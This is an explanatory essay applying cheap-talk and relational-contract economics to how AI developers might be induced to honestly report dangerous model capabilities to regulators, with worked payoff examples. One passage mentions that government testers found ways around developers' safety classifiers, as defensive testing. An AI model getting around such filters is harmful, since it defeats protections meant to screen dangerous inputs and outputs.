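# Honest reporting of dangerous AI capabilities through repeated, voluntary rewards

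## Why might a developer misreport a dangerous capability to an overseer who cannot check?

A company that develops an AI model usually tests it before release and learns things that nobody outside the company knows, such as whether the model can break into well-defended computer systems or give useful help to someone making a pathogen. The developer may then report its findings to an overseer, a regulator or auditor who decides how strictly to restrict the model. Reports of more dangerous capabilities lead to stricter restrictions, which delay the developer and cost it money. The developer therefore has a reason to understate the danger, and an overseer who cannot repeat the tests has no direct way to catch it.

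One possible remedy is to reward honest reporting informally over a long series of reports. Economists call such an informal agreement a relational contract. No court enforces it, but the parties keep to it because they would lose more in future dealings by breaking it than they would gain today. Economists developed the theory to describe dealings with workers, suppliers and lobbyists, so it needs some adapting to apply to AI developers and overseers. The AI examples and worked numbers below are illustrations that do not come from the economists' papers.

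### Motives for a false or vague report

Overseers know less than developers do about the models that developers use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly relying on such models for their own research, with little outside oversight. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not specify what they must disclose about the deployments themselves. According to the paper, developers also have a motive to leave things out, because admitting that their models work with much autonomy and little human review may draw scrutiny from regulators and the public.

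They argue that candour still benefits developers, because open developers earn more trust and because a company that spots a worrying use early can deal with it before it becomes an incident. But they say disclosure builds trust partly because it creates a record against which outsiders can assess later claims. That record is much less useful if outsiders can never assess the claims.

A developer may also keep quiet about a danger to avoid spurring on its rivals. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has proof of a hazard and decides whether to publish it. Defenders use the warning to patch their systems, but a competitor infers from it that the laboratory is probably ahead and may speed up its own research. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most when this happens, so they keep quiet more often. Rewards for reporting bring out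 more warnings in this model, but over a wide range they also raise the chance that each warning prompts a competitor to speed up. Ding assumes that published warnings are verifiable, so a laboratory can hide a danger but cannot invent one or misstate its severity. The problem is harder for an overseer who must take the developer's word, because the developer could do those things too.

Some developers might also gain by overstating a danger, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. Ding recounts how the developer Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and how the chief executive of its competitor OpenAI then called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A competitor's remark is poor evidence of Anthropic's reasons, however. The theory below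 covers the simpler case, in which a developer always wants a milder response than the overseer does.

### Why a single costless report carries so little

The developer has private information, and the overseer cannot verify its report. Economists call such a report cheap talk if it also commits nobody to anything and the developer gives up nothing by sending it. Cheap talk can still be believable. A taxi driver, for example, has every reason to believe a passenger who tells him where she wants to go, because they both want her to get there. But a developer may have reason to misreport if it and the overseer want different things.

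Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much information a sender reveals when its preferences differ from the receiver's. In their model, the sender observes a number and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They proved that in any equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone), the sender in effect divides the range of possible findings into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more the message can convey. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and repaired the proof, leaving the theorem unchanged.

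A small example shows where the intervals come from. Let θ be the severity of the capability discovered, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (harmless) to 1 (gravest). Suppose the overseer wants a response with strictness θ, and the developer wants one milder by 0.05. If the overseer believed exact reports, the developer would report 0.05 less than the truth. She would expect this and add 0.05 back, the developer would then understate the severity by more, and exact reporting would break down.

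Three broad reports are possible in equilibrium: "below 0.53", "between 0.53 and 0.87" and "above 0.87". The overseer responds to each with the middle of its interval, 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93. A developer whose finding is exactly 0.53 wants a response of 0.48, halfway between 0.27 and 0.70, so it does not care which of the two lower reports it sends. With any graver finding, it prefers the middle report to the lowest, because 0.70 is closer than 0.27 to the response it wants. The jump between responses keeps it honest. Finer reports would make the jumps smaller and understating more tempting. With a gap of 0.05, no equilibrium has more than three reports that lead to different responses. Once the gap reaches 0.25, there is only one, and the overseer learns nothing.

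The developer in the example never lies, because its finding is in the interval it names. But the overseer gets only a vague report, since she knows the developer's interests and would discount a more precise one. This vagueness hurts the developer too. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the finding, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. A developer therefore has its own reason to look for a way to be believed.

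### Agreements that hold because the parties will meet again

A developer and an overseer usually deal with each other more than once. In the survey *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, Watson (2021) notes that almost all contracts are enforced partly by outsiders and partly by the parties themselves. AI reporting fits this description because a statute can compel a developer to file a report by a certain date, but no court can make the developer be honest about a finding that only it has seen.

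Labour economists faced the same problem with effort. An employer can often tell good work from bad without being able to prove the difference to a judge, so a court cannot enforce a contract that promises a bonus for good work. Bull (1987), in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, showed in a simple model that worker and employer can still trade efficiently because the employer's reputation inside the firm keeps the agreement in force. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, worked out every combination of wages and performance that such an agreement can sustain.

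Their condition depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a party puts on the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a gain of 10 next period counts as 9 today. A gain of 1 in every future period is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), or 9 when δ is 0.9. Suppose good work costs the worker 10 each period, and the worker and firm jointly gain 4 more each period by staying together than by parting. The agreement can hold if 4 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 10, which requires δ to be at least about 0.71. If δ is 0.5, the future gains are worth only 4, and the worker shirks.

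The condition depends only on the joint gain, not on how the two sides split it. MacLeod and Malcomson explained why in their 2023 retrospective, *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment: Thirty Years On*. If the worker stands to gain from continuing the relationship, that prospect motivates the worker directly. If the firm stands to gain, it will pay a discretionary bonus to keep the relationship going, and the bonus motivates the worker. A voluntary transfer, meaning money or a favour that the giver is legally free to withhold, thus lets one side's interest in the future motivate the other.

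The penalty for breaking the agreement is the loss of future cooperation. A well-known problem is that both sides would do better to forgive a breach and carry on, and if they both know this in advance, the threat is not credible. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) contains a solution, which MacLeod and Malcomson credit in part to earlier work on repeated games. After a breach, the parties keep cooperating as efficiently as before, but on terms that give the future gains to the injured side. These terms punish the offender without wasting any gains from cooperation, and the injured side has no reason to renegotiate.

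Levin also modeled cases where one party knows something the other does not, but in his models the informed party also acts on the information. In AI oversight, the developer has the information but the overseer makes the decision. Kolotilin and Li (2021) studied separate roles like these in *Relational communication*. They added repetition and voluntary transfers to Crawford and Sobel's model and found that such transfers can make even an unverifiable report believable.

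### What could change hands

Kolotilin and Li give the examples of a lobbyist who makes political contributions and a film studio that gives a director bonuses or extra funding. Paying a regulator in cash would be bribery in most places, so a developer and a regulator would have to use other kinds of transfers.

An overseer could offer faster review of the developer's next product, lighter routine inspection, favourable treatment in government procurement or public credit for honesty. She could also save the developer from duplicating work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing outside assessors inside AI companies, notes that the developer recovers some of the cost if it can also use the same evidence to meet its legal reporting duties.

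A developer could lend the overseer technical staff or computing power for her own tests, give her access to unreleased systems and internal documents, or accept a delay without contesting it. Some developers already grant such access. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them, so granting access also benefited the companies.

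Whether something on these lists counts as a transfer depends on how the parties use it. A review that the law requires within ninety days is not a reward, because the overseer may not withhold it. Lighter inspection of the same model that the developer has just reported as dangerous is a milder response to the report, and the theory should treat it as that rather than as a transfer. Favours also tend to give the recipient less than the giver gives up. In Kolotilin and Li's model, one side receives in full whatever the other gives up, but a month's delay may hurt a developer far more than it helps the overseer.

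### A running example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from real developers or regulators. In each period the developer tests a new model and privately learns its finding θ, which is again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. It sends a report, and the overseer chooses a response d, where a higher number means a stricter decision. Either side may also make voluntary transfers to the other. As in Kolotilin and Li, each finding is independent of the last and the overseer never learns the true finding. Both assumptions are strong, since successive AI models resemble each other and accidents sometimes reveal the truth.

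The overseer prefers the response 3θ and the developer prefers θ/3. They agree about a harmless model, which neither wants to restrict, and they disagree more the graver the finding. Each party's payoff, before any transfers, takes the quadratic form that Kolotilin and Li use:

payoff = stake × (preferred response × d − d²/2)

A party's payoff is highest when the response d equals the one it prefers. Any distance from that point lowers the payoff by the party's stake times half the distance squared, so a response twice as far off does four times the damage. The stake is the party's weight in the joint payoff, which is the sum of the developer's and the overseer's payoffs, and the two stakes add up to 1. Harm to anyone else counts only to the extent that the developer or the overseer cares about it.

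For any finding, the joint-best response maximises the joint payoff. With these payoffs, it is the average of the two preferred responses, weighted by the stakes. In Case A the overseer's stake is 0.75, so the joint-best response is 0.75 × 3θ + 0.25 × θ/3 = 7θ/3. In Case B her stake is 0.25, so it is 0.25 × 3θ + 0.75 × θ/3 = θ.

| Finding θ | Overseer prefers | Developer prefers | Joint-best, Case A | Joint-best, Case B |
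|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

In Case A, the overseer's wishes are fairly close to what is best for the pair, but in Case B she would respond three times as strictly.

If the developer and overseer met only once and exchanged only a report, with no direct penalty for misreporting, the report would carry no information. If the overseer took reports at face value, the developer would report one-ninth of the true finding, since her response would be three times θ/9, exactly the θ/3 it wants. Vaguer reports would carry no information either. Her responses must average 1.5, three times the average finding, so if different reports led to different responses, the strictest would exceed 1.5. But the developer never wants a response above 1/3, even for the gravest finding, so it would always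 prefer a milder response and never send the report that led to the strictest one.

The overseer therefore responds with a strictness of 1.5 whatever the developer tells her. That is half of what she would want for the gravest model, and it heavily restricts a harmless model that both of them would prefer to leave alone. A developer with a harmless model loses 1.125 times its stake, about 0.28 in Case A and 0.84 in Case B, and would accept any smaller loss to be believed.

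## How can voluntary payments make an unverifiable report believable?

A developer cannot prove that its model is harmless by saying so, because a developer with a dangerous model can say the same. But it may be able to convince the overseer by handing over something valuable with its report, if a developer with a dangerous model would not give up as much to make the same claim. Kolotilin and Li worked out how large such payments must be and what other conditions must hold.

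### The order of moves

Each period of their model has five steps:

1. Before anyone knows the finding, either side may pay the other.
2. The developer privately learns the finding.
3. The developer sends its report, and either side may make a payment at the same time.
4. The overseer chooses her response.
5. Either side may make a later payment.

A new period then begins with a new finding, unrelated to the last. Nobody has to make or accept a payment. Both sides immediately see every report, payment and response, know each other's payoffs, and share a discount factor δ. The later payment in step 5 is mostly a convenience, since the next period's upfront payment could replace it without changing what the parties can achieve.

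The overseer never observes the developer's finding, or her own payoff, from which she might infer it. A developer that understates its finding and makes the payment that goes with the false report looks exactly like an honest developer with a safer model. The overseer can never punish this lie, however long the relationship lasts, so honesty must be the developer's best choice when it reports.

### What each side must be willing to do

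Kolotilin and Li's Proposition 1 states when a pattern of reports and responses can last. It sets one condition for each side:

- **Developer:** the overseer's responses must never become milder as findings become graver.
- **Overseer:** her temptation, meaning what she would gain today by choosing the response she prefers over the agreed one, must never exceed the discounted value of the relationship. This value is δ/(1 − δ) times the joint gain per period, measured against the worst payoffs to which the two sides can hold each other.

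If both conditions hold, some set of payments makes both sides willing to follow the pattern. If either fails, no payments will do.

The developer's condition is so weak because the developer is assumed to mind strictness less when its model is more dangerous, though it always prefers a milder response than the overseer does. In Case A of the running example, where the developer's stake is 0.25, a response of 2 instead of 1 costs it 0.375 if its model is harmless and about 0.29 if its model is as dangerous as possible. If the overseer offers the milder response for a price of 0.33, only the developer with the harmless model, of these two, will pay, so the overseer can tell them apart. If the agreement instead gave the milder response to the more dangerous model, no price could work, because the developer with the harmless model would always be willing to pay more for it.

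This assumption may not hold for every AI company. A developer that cared only about the cost of restrictions would value the milder response at 0.375 whatever it found, so the overseer would learn nothing about the finding from the developer's willingness to pay. The developer must have some reason of its own to want a more dangerous model restricted more, such as legal liability, its reputation or real concern about harm. The reason can be weak, since the developer in the example wants only a ninth of the strictness the overseer wants.

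### How much the developer must pay

Suppose δ = 0, so neither side cares about the future. The overseer then always chooses the response she prefers, which is 3θ if she believes the finding is θ. She learns θ exactly only if the payment makes the true report the best one for every possible finding.

The calculation uses a standard piece of reasoning called the envelope argument. Let V(θ) be the developer's payoff, after its payment, when it reports honestly. Now suppose the finding is very slightly graver. The developer will change its report slightly too, but this has almost no effect on its payoff, because it was already sending the best report. Only the direct effect of the graver finding matters. In Case A, the developer's payoff before payments is 0.25 × (θd/3 − d²/2), so the direct effect is d/12 per unit of θ, or θ/4 when d = 3θ. Adding up these effects from 0 to θ gives

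V(θ) = V(0) + θ²/8.

But V(θ) is also the developer's payoff from the response 3θ, which is −7θ²/8, minus the payment t(θ). Setting the two expressions equal gives

t(θ) = −V(0) − θ².

Honest reporting therefore fixes how the payment varies with the finding, but not its overall level. Kolotilin and Li set the level so that the smallest payment is zero. In Case A this gives

**t(θ) = 1 − θ².**

A developer must pay 1 if it reports a harmless model, and pays nothing if it reports the most serious finding. A developer that finds θ but reports r loses (θ − r)²/8 compared with telling the truth, whether it understates or overstates the danger.

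Their Corollary 1 states that when δ = 0, the parties can sustain any way of reporting in which each report covers an unbroken range of findings, as long as the overseer responds to each report as she prefers. This includes full separation, in which every finding gets its own report. The parties do not need a shared future, a good reputation or any way of checking the report.

In Case A the payment makes the report's words unnecessary, because each finding goes with a different amount. The words matter again if the developer wants a milder response than the overseer for some findings and a stricter one for others, because the same payment can then go with several findings.

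### Why reassurance needs backing and alarm does not

A developer wants the overseer to believe its model is safe, so a dishonest one would report "safe". That report must therefore cost enough to deter lying. A false report of grave danger needs no fee, because it already brings severe restrictions on the developer. A flat fee for every report would not deter lying, because the developer would pay the same amount whatever it reported.

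An AI developer's payment might be computing power or staff that it lends the overseer for her own tests. The company would lend a lot if it reports that its new model is harmless, and nothing if it reports a seriously dangerous capability. If the payment does not match any honest report, the overseer assumes the worst.

This presumption explains why a developer with a harmless model pays as much as 1, even though, as calculated earlier, it would lose only about 0.28 if the overseer ignored it. Once the overseer expects payments, she treats a claim of safety without one as the most serious finding and responds with 3. The developer would then lose 1.125, so paying 1 is slightly better. The theory also allows an arrangement without payments. If the overseer ignored every report and every payment, the developer would have no reason to pay, and neither side could do better by changing its behaviour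 alone.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses an entry fee in a similar way. AI providers pay the fee to enter a market and receive a licence whose value depends on how their system performs on test data. The regulator designs the licences so that only compliant providers can expect to earn the fee back, and the others stay away. This regulator sees evidence about each system, even if it is noisy, whereas the overseer in Kolotilin and Li's model has none and must rely on the payment alone to make a report believable.

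Because the overseer has no evidence to check reports against, the payments must be very precise. A developer that reports a finding of 0.6 as 0.5 suffers 0.109 less from restrictions but pays 0.110 more, so honesty leaves it better off by only about 0.001. Suppose the overseer keeps to the same payments and takes reports at face value. If the developer's stake is 10% larger than she thinks, its best report is only 58% of the true finding. If its stake is 10% smaller, it reports every finding above about 0.11 as the gravest possible. Kolotilin and Li avoid this problem by assuming that both sides know each other's payoffs. A real overseer would have to estimate what a month's delay is worth to a company that has a strong incentive to mislead her about that too.

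### How the overseer can give the money back

The developer in Case A pays an average of two-thirds per period across all findings. It would prefer no reporting if it got nothing in return, but the overseer can compensate it with the upfront payment in step 1. She makes this payment before the developer knows its finding, so the amount is the same for every finding and does not affect which report is best for the developer.

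She has a reason to pay even if δ = 0, because if she withholds the upfront payment, the developer sends an uninformative report in the same period. In Case A, an upfront payment between about 0.74 and 0.95 lets both sides expect to do better than they would without informative reports. The table shows what happens if the payment is 0.8.

| Finding θ | Overseer's response | Developer pays with its report | Developer's net receipts |
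|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.80 |

In effect, the overseer rewards bad news, as the last column suggests, by letting the developer keep money that it already has. The developer receives 0.8 in advance and gives back more than that if it wants her to believe that its model is harmless. The order of payments matters, because when only the receiver of the reports pays, as in Sadakane (2023), *Multistage information transmission with voluntary monetary transfers*, reports still reveal only a range.

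In the table, developers with graver findings have higher net receipts, but stricter restrictions cancel most of the gain. A developer with the gravest finding has net receipts 1 higher than a developer with a harmless model and loses 0.875 to the restrictions, so it ends up 0.125 better off. The theoretical model can't show whether this would encourage companies to build dangerous AI, because it assumes that the severity of each finding is random and that developers don't choose what they build.

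### Burning money instead of paying it

A developer could also back its report by giving up something valuable in a way that benefits nobody. Economists call this burning money. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) adds it to Crawford and Sobel's model. *Optimal signaling with cheap talk and money burning* (Karamychev and Visser, 2016) gives the examples of brand advertising, which shows mainly that the company could afford it, and a political prisoner's hunger strike. An AI company might burn money by leaving its computers idle for a month.

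Kolotilin and Li show that if δ = 0, burning money supports exactly the same reports and responses as a payment, because the developer cares only about what it gives up and not about who receives it. Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem, which concerned combinations of vague and exact reports. However, he confirmed that a sender can reveal everything by burning money. In his schedule, as in the one above, each sender is just indifferent between its true report and a very slightly more favourable one.

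Unlike a payment to the overseer, burned money is lost to both parties. In Case A, the joint payoff is 0.625 per period without informative reports and about 0.83 if the developer pays the overseer for full separation, a gain of 0.21. If the developer burned the same amounts instead, the pair would lose an average of 0.67 to gain 0.21, and would be better off with no reports. Karamychev and Visser found that, under broad assumptions, burning money to reveal everything is never the sender's best choice, and the sender does better by leaving at least some findings vague.

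Many of the favours that AI developers and regulators could exchange would transfer only part of the value the giver gives up and waste the rest. In Case A, full separation leaves the pair better off only if the overseer receives at least 69% of the value the developer gives up, even if the upfront payment loses nothing. Lending the overseer computing power she needs would probably meet this threshold, but a delay that inconveniences the developer and does little for her would not.

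How much the developer can convey also depends on how much it can give up. Kartik proved that as the amount a sender can give up shrinks towards zero, communication becomes almost as coarse as it is with words alone. In Case A, the developer can convey nothing with words alone, and the same is true if it can give up no more than about 0.28. To report every finding exactly, it must be able to give up as much as 1.

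Repeated dealings are a poor substitute for payments. In *Goodwill in communication*, Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) studied an expert who repeatedly advises a decision maker, with no payments and no feedback on whether the advice was good or was followed. They proved that this relationship is equivalent to a single round of advice in which the expert can burn a limited amount of money. The relationship often helps, but it can never give the expert full power to commit in advance to a way of reporting. In Kolotilin and Li's model, payments give the developer that power at no cost to the pair, for any way of reporting in which each report covers an unbroken range.

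### The overseer's promise is the hard one

In Kolotilin and Li's model, payments can secure the developer's honesty, the most common worry about unverifiable reports, even if the developer and overseer will never meet again. The overseer's promise to restrain her response once she knows the truth does require a long relationship.

With a finding of 1 in Case A, the overseer prefers a response of 3, but the joint-best response is only about 2.33. She already has the report and the payment when she decides, and no court will stop her from choosing 3. Her temptation is her stake times half the squared distance between the two responses. The distance is 3θ − 7θ/3 = 2θ/3, so the temptation is

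0.75 × (2θ/3)²/2 = θ²/6.

It rises from 0.015 for a finding of 0.3 to 0.167 for the most serious finding. The overseer is therefore most likely to break the agreement just after the developer reports a very dangerous capability.

Now suppose that a breach ends informative reporting for good. The joint payoff is about 0.907 per period with full separation and joint-best responses, and 0.625 without informative reports, so a breach destroys 0.282 in every future period. The overseer will keep the agreement after any finding if

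0.282 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.167,

which requires **δ to be at least about 0.37**. As in the employment agreements described earlier, the calculation can count the whole joint gain. The parties can set the upfront payment so that she receives it all, or the developer can use its own share to reward her with a later payment when she has kept her word.

Joint-best responses also lower the payment needed for honest reporting. Because the overseer reacts less strongly to bad news, the developer gains less by hiding it, and the payment for a claim of harmlessness falls from 1 to 0.58. But most of the benefit does not depend on the overseer's promise of restraint, since exact reports bring 0.21 of the possible gain of 0.28 even without that restraint.

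As with employment agreements, the threat to end cooperation for good may not be believable. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies this problem when an expert repeatedly advises a decision maker without payments. The decision maker can get honest advice and use it entirely for her own ends by threatening to ignore the expert forever after a lie. But the paper proves that she cannot get this outcome, or anything close to it, if the two can renegotiate after a breach. She must then compromise, for example by acting on honest advice in a way that partly suits the expert.

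Payments can replace permanent silence as the punishment for a broken promise. In Kolotilin and Li's arrangement, an overseer who breaks her word pays a penalty at the start of the next period, and informative reporting then continues. If she refuses to pay, the developer tells her nothing for that period, and the penalty is due again in the next. The penalty can be large enough to hurt her as much as permanent silence would, so the figure of 0.37 still applies. Renegotiation could still weaken the threat, because a period of silence hurts both sides, but they have to carry out the threat only if she refuses to pay.

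The required δ can be lower still if the developer is threatened with something worse than silence. In the developer's worst equilibrium, the overseer responds as strictly as she credibly can and still collects payments for the developer's reports. With that equilibrium as the threat, joint-best responses in Case A require a δ of only about 0.10. But an agreement at that limit gives the overseer almost everything and leaves the developer much worse off in later periods than if it reported nothing, so it could work only if the developer could not leave the relationship.

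## Can rewards from the overseer do the work if the developer cannot pay?

The payments that make a developer's reports believable look a lot like bribes. In the theory they only back up a claim, but a prosecutor would see a company paying its regulator and getting a lenient decision. If the law forbids these payments, the overseer may have to make all the payments herself.

### What bribery law rules out

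The U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses* makes it a crime to corruptly give or promise a public official "anything of value" to influence an official act. It also covers promises to give something to another person or entity, so a developer could not get around it by donating to the overseer's favourite charity. Lending computing power or staff to her agency could also count as bribery if the developer meant the loan to sway a decision. Bribery carries a maximum prison sentence of fifteen years. Giving a gift because of an official act is a lesser offence, unless the law provides for the gift.

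Keeping the arrangement informal would not help. Bribery requires an exchange of one thing for another, but a pattern of payments and official acts can prove that exchange, according to *Particular Elements*, the Justice Department's guidance page on the offence. A relational contract in which the developer pays is such a pattern.

There is also an economic case for the ban. *Managing Consultation for Money* models an expert who can send a decision maker both advice and money. The decision maker can gain by ignoring free advice, because the expert will then pay to be believed, even if the two want the same thing. A regulator who could collect such payments would have a reason to disbelieve honest developers.

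### Lawful ways for a developer to give something up

The developer's claim would be just as believable if the money went to the public treasury. A statute could set a fee for each possible report, since a court can see which report a developer filed and whether it paid the matching fee.

In Case A with joint-best responses, the fee would be 0.58 for a claim that the model is harmless and would fall to zero for the most serious finding. The average fee would be 0.39. The government could return that amount as a fixed rebate, whatever the developer reported, and break even over time. The developer would expect to do slightly better than if the overseer ignored its reports.

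The overseer's restraint would still depend on an informal promise. Honest reports would be worth 0.226 per period to her, even after she gives up her preferred response, and breaking the promise after the most serious finding would gain her 0.167 once. She would keep her word if δ is at least about 0.42, close to the 0.37 required when the developer can pay her directly.

This scheme's weakness is that its fee schedule depends on an accurate estimate of the developer's stake. As calculated earlier, a 10% error in that estimate is enough to prevent honest reporting, and a legislature would probably be slow to correct it.

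Burning money would not enrich any official either, but even with joint-best responses, it would waste an average of 0.39 per period in Case A and gain only 0.28. The overseer could impose a similar burden by demanding more paperwork from developers that claim their models are safe. In *Delegation and nonmonetary incentives*, Ambrus and Egorov (2017) use bureaucratic procedures as their leading example of a cost that benefits nobody directly. They show that an employer's best contract may include such costs even if the employer can also pay the employee, as long as those payments cannot fall below a set minimum. In *Money burning in the theory of delegation*, Amador and Bagwell (2020) give sufficient conditions for such waste to be worthwhile.

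Legally required access to the developer's systems may be useful to the overseer, but it would not make the developer's reports more honest, because the developer cannot offer more of it to back up a reassuring report.

### Case A when only the overseer pays

Suppose the developer gives up nothing. The overseer hears the report, chooses the response that is best for the two of them jointly, and then pays a reward that depends on the report. She would never pay it if they had no future dealings, so this arrangement needs a lasting relationship from the start.

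The envelope argument again determines how the reward must vary. The joint-best response is 7θ/3, which gives the developer a payoff of −0.486θ² before any reward. For honest reporting to be its best choice, its payoff including the reward must rise as 0.097θ². The reward must make up the difference:

**reward = 0.097θ² + 0.486θ² = 0.583θ².**

A developer earns nothing if its model is harmless and 0.583 for the most serious finding. The overseer could add a fixed amount to every reward without affecting honesty, but she has no reason to. She cannot subtract a fixed amount, because a developer with a harmless model would then have to pay her.

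After each report, the overseer can break her promise in two ways at once, by choosing the stricter response she prefers and by withholding the reward. The table shows what she would save.

| Finding θ | Agreed response | Saved by keeping the reward | Gained by choosing her preferred response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.053 | 0.015 | 0.068 |
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.210 | 0.060 | 0.270 |
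| 0.9 | 2.10 | 0.473 | 0.135 | 0.608 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0.750 |

The overseer gains little if she keeps her word. Exact reports would be worth 0.281 per period to her if she could get them without giving rewards and respond as she liked. Restraint reduces that gain by an average of 0.056 and the rewards reduce it by 0.194, which leaves 0.031. Her payoff is 0.875 per period, compared with 0.844 if she ignores every report.

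The worst the developer can do to her is to stop sending informative reports for good. She will therefore keep her word after the gravest finding only if

0.031 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.750,

which requires **δ to be at least 0.96**. In other words, the whole future must matter to her at least 24 times as much as a single period, which is a lot to ask of an official who may soon change jobs.

The threshold was only 0.37 when the developer could pay. The joint gain from honest reporting is about 0.282 per period in both arrangements, but here the developer gets 0.251 of it and cannot pass any of that to the overseer. Compared with the arrangement in which the developer can pay, the overseer would lose only a ninth as much by breaking her word and could save four and a half times as much.

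If the overseer paid rewards but responded as strictly as she liked, the developer would have more reason to understate the danger, and the reward would have to rise to θ². She would net 0.792 per period, less than if she ignored the reports. Restraint is worthwhile for her in Case A because it lowers the reward needed for honest reporting.

### Case B when only the overseer pays

In Case B, where the joint-best response is only θ, the same calculation gives a reward of 0.25θ². This is smaller than in Case A, but the overseer does much worse, netting 0.125 per period against 0.281 if she ignores the reports.

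This scheme fails however patient the overseer is, because she does better without it. Even before she pays any rewards, learning the truth and holding back to the joint-best responses gives her only 0.208, which is less than she would get by responding to every model with a strictness of 1.5.

If the developer can pay, it can share its large gain with the overseer, and the agreement can still work. Otherwise, the overseer would need a different bargain, perhaps with less restraint or less detailed reports. Exact reports with no restraint would require a reward of 3θ², which would cost her an average of 1 per period, far more than the information is worth to her.

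### Why honesty is expensive to buy

The overseer pays so much because raising the reward for one finding forces her to raise it for every more serious finding too. If she offered more only for a report of 0.5, a developer with a finding of 0.6 would be tempted to report 0.5. Economists call the developer's resulting gain an information rent, a profit that a party earns by knowing something the other side does not.

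Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, calculated the cost to an investor of paying a financial adviser. The adviser knows the best amount to invest, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but wants the investor to invest more than that by a fixed amount b. The investor's payoff is zero if she invests the best amount without paying, and −0.083 on average if she ignores the adviser. If she pays for complete honesty, her payoff is −b, which is worse than ignoring the adviser if b is 0.25, for example. If the adviser can also pay the investor, her payoff is +0.083 whatever the bias, because the adviser will pay to prevent an uninformed decision.

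In Ottaviani's model a court enforces the payments, so broken promises don't explain the expense. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, also assume enforceable payments, and let the decision maker choose freely after hearing the advice. They prove that she can always buy complete honesty, but that doing so is never her best choice. In the standard case, with quadratic payoffs and every finding equally likely, buying complete honesty is worse for her than offering no payment. Her best contract buys exact reports over at most a quarter of the range of findings and pays nothing for the vague reports that cover the rest.

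The adviser in the model wants a higher decision than the decision maker does, but a developer wants a milder one, so the pattern of payment reverses. An overseer would pay for detailed reports of the gravest findings and accept vague, unpaid reports of the milder ones.

Suppose that in Case A the developer reports every finding below 0.5 as "below 0.5" and receives no reward for it. The overseer responds with 0.58, the joint-best response to the average of those findings. A developer with a finding of exactly 0.5 is now less tempted to understate it, because the vague report brings more restrictions than an exact report of a very mild finding would. The reward for reporting 0.5 therefore falls from 0.146 to 0.103, and the reward for each more dangerous finding falls by the same 0.043. The overseer can no longer tell a harmless model from a moderately dangerous one, but the smaller rewards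 more than make up for this, and her net payoff rises from 0.875 to 0.887. The required δ falls from 0.96 to 0.94.

Krishna and Morgan also studied a decision maker who can commit to her decisions as well as her payments. Whenever she pays, her best decision lies between what she wants and what the adviser wants, because compromising lets her pay less. Restraint lowers the overseer's costs in Case A for the same reason. If the adviser's bias is greater than 1, the width of the range of possible findings, she does best by offering no contract. The conflict in the running example grows with the finding, so that cutoff does not apply directly, but it makes the failure in Case B less surprising.

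Kolotilin and Li's model has no information rents because the developer can pay to be believed. Any vagueness in the model's best agreements therefore serves some purpose other than saving on rewards.

### If the developer sets the price

So far the overseer has offered the smallest rewards that produce honest reports, but a developer with valuable information might demand more. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, let two learning programs bargain over payment for information. One, the receiver, collected apples on a grid but could see only about a tenth of it. The other, the sender, saw the whole grid and offered directions in return for a share of what the receiver collected.

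In one version, the sender valued apples and diamonds equally, while the receiver wanted only apples. Without payments, the receiver scored an average of 33 and the sender 50. When the sender could charge, the receiver scored 5.5 and the sender 69. The receiver still did better than the −21 it scored alone, but the sender took most of the benefit. The result was similar when both wanted exactly the same things.

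The share also made the sender more helpful, because it now profited from the receiver's apples. An overseer has no comparable earnings to share, because an honest report benefits her mostly by preventing harm.

Sreenivas and Larson assume that the receiver has to pay once it accepts the deal. If payment is voluntary, a high price can cause the deal to fail, because an overseer that gains little from a deal loses little by breaking it. In Case A, if the developer demanded 0.02 more for every report, the overseer's gain would fall from 0.031 to 0.011 per period, and the required δ would rise to about 0.99.

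### Which rewards could work

A useful reward has to be large. In Case A, the restrictions that follow the most serious finding lower the developer's payoff by 0.486 compared with no restrictions, and the reward for reporting that finding is 0.583, so the overseer must more than compensate the developer for the restrictions she imposes. Public praise for honesty is unlikely to be worth that much to a company that has to postpone a major product.

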